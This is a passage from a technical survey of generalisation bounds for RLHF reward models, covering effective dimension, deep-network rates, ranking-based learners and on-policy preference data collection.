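| √slope × √(dC/n) | 100 | 25 | 10.5 | 0.7 |

For a target loss of 0.1 and η = 0.1, the KL-regularised bound gives dimension limits close to those in the last row. For a target loss of 0.01, it allows about ten times as many dimensions as that row's formula does.

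Whether a real reward model could meet these limits depends on its kernel's eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues sum to 1 and each is half the previous one, the effective dimension at 100,000 comparisons is 8. If they shrink as j^−2, it is about 67. If the comparisons spread evenly over the 4,096 last-layer features of Llama 2 7B, it is about 1,150. The worst-case effective dimension for a ReLU kernel with 20 inputs is about 56,000.

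So, at least ignoring constants, the best bound in the table could be informative for a reward model with a rapidly shrinking spectrum and moderate reward differences, but it is uninformative for a generic wide network. Anyone with a reward model and its training data can check which case applies by computing the difference-kernel matrix for a sample of comparisons.

### Deep networks that learn features

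Theories that do not assume the lazy regime also have problems. Luo and colleagues bound the squared error of deep ReLU networks, but if the input has 4,096 dimensions and the reward has two bounded derivatives, halving that bound takes about 2^2050 times as many comparisons. For 100,000 comparisons, the theorem's formulas give a network about 700,000 layers deep and 7 × 10^13 units wide.

Real embeddings probably vary in far fewer than 4,096 directions. If the rate depended on an intrinsic dimension of 10 instead, halving the squared error would take only 128 times as much data. Wu and colleagues obtained a result of this type for low-dimensional data in 2023, using the Minkowski dimension, which can describe even very irregular sets, but their learner receives rewards rather than comparisons. Their approach doesn't directly extend to the theorem of Luo and colleagues, which assumes that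 the inputs have a probability density over the full space and therefore excludes data on a lower-dimensional surface.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so a binary classifier could replace the Bradley–Terry model. It tests both approaches in more than 12,000 experimental setups. Correct rankings are enough for best-of-n sampling, where the responses all answer the same prompt, but KL-regularised training also depends on the size of each reward difference, which it weighs against the KL term. A learner that needs only rankings could avoid much of the link-slope penalty.

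### Using the bounds to collect better data

A bound that is far too large can still be useful, because it shows which comparisons would reduce it most. The pairs with the largest feature norms are the natural candidates, and their ranking doesn't depend on the confidence width, which contains most of the enormous constants.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* shows how much collecting new data can help. In its linear setting, an offline learner needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to reach an error of ε, where C is the feature-level coverage. A learner that updates its policy after each batch and draws the next batch from the new policy needs about C log(1/ε). Ignoring constants, with C = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the offline learner needs 100,000 comparisons and the on-policy learner needs 2,300. The paper also describes a way to design the set of comparisons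 in advance, which removes the dependence on coverage and needs only two rounds. In its language-model experiments, training on fresh responses did better than training on a fixed dataset.

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to nonlinear reward models. Its bound uses the covariance of gradient differences at the *trained* weights, so the features can change during training. A learner can also use the bound to choose new pairs. However, the bound requires every eigenvalue of this covariance to be positive, and with 100,000 comparisons and a billion parameters, at least 99.99% of them are zero. Adding a regularisation constant and using the effective dimension, as the tangent-kernel bounds do, might fix this, but a proof would also have to control how the gradients change during training.
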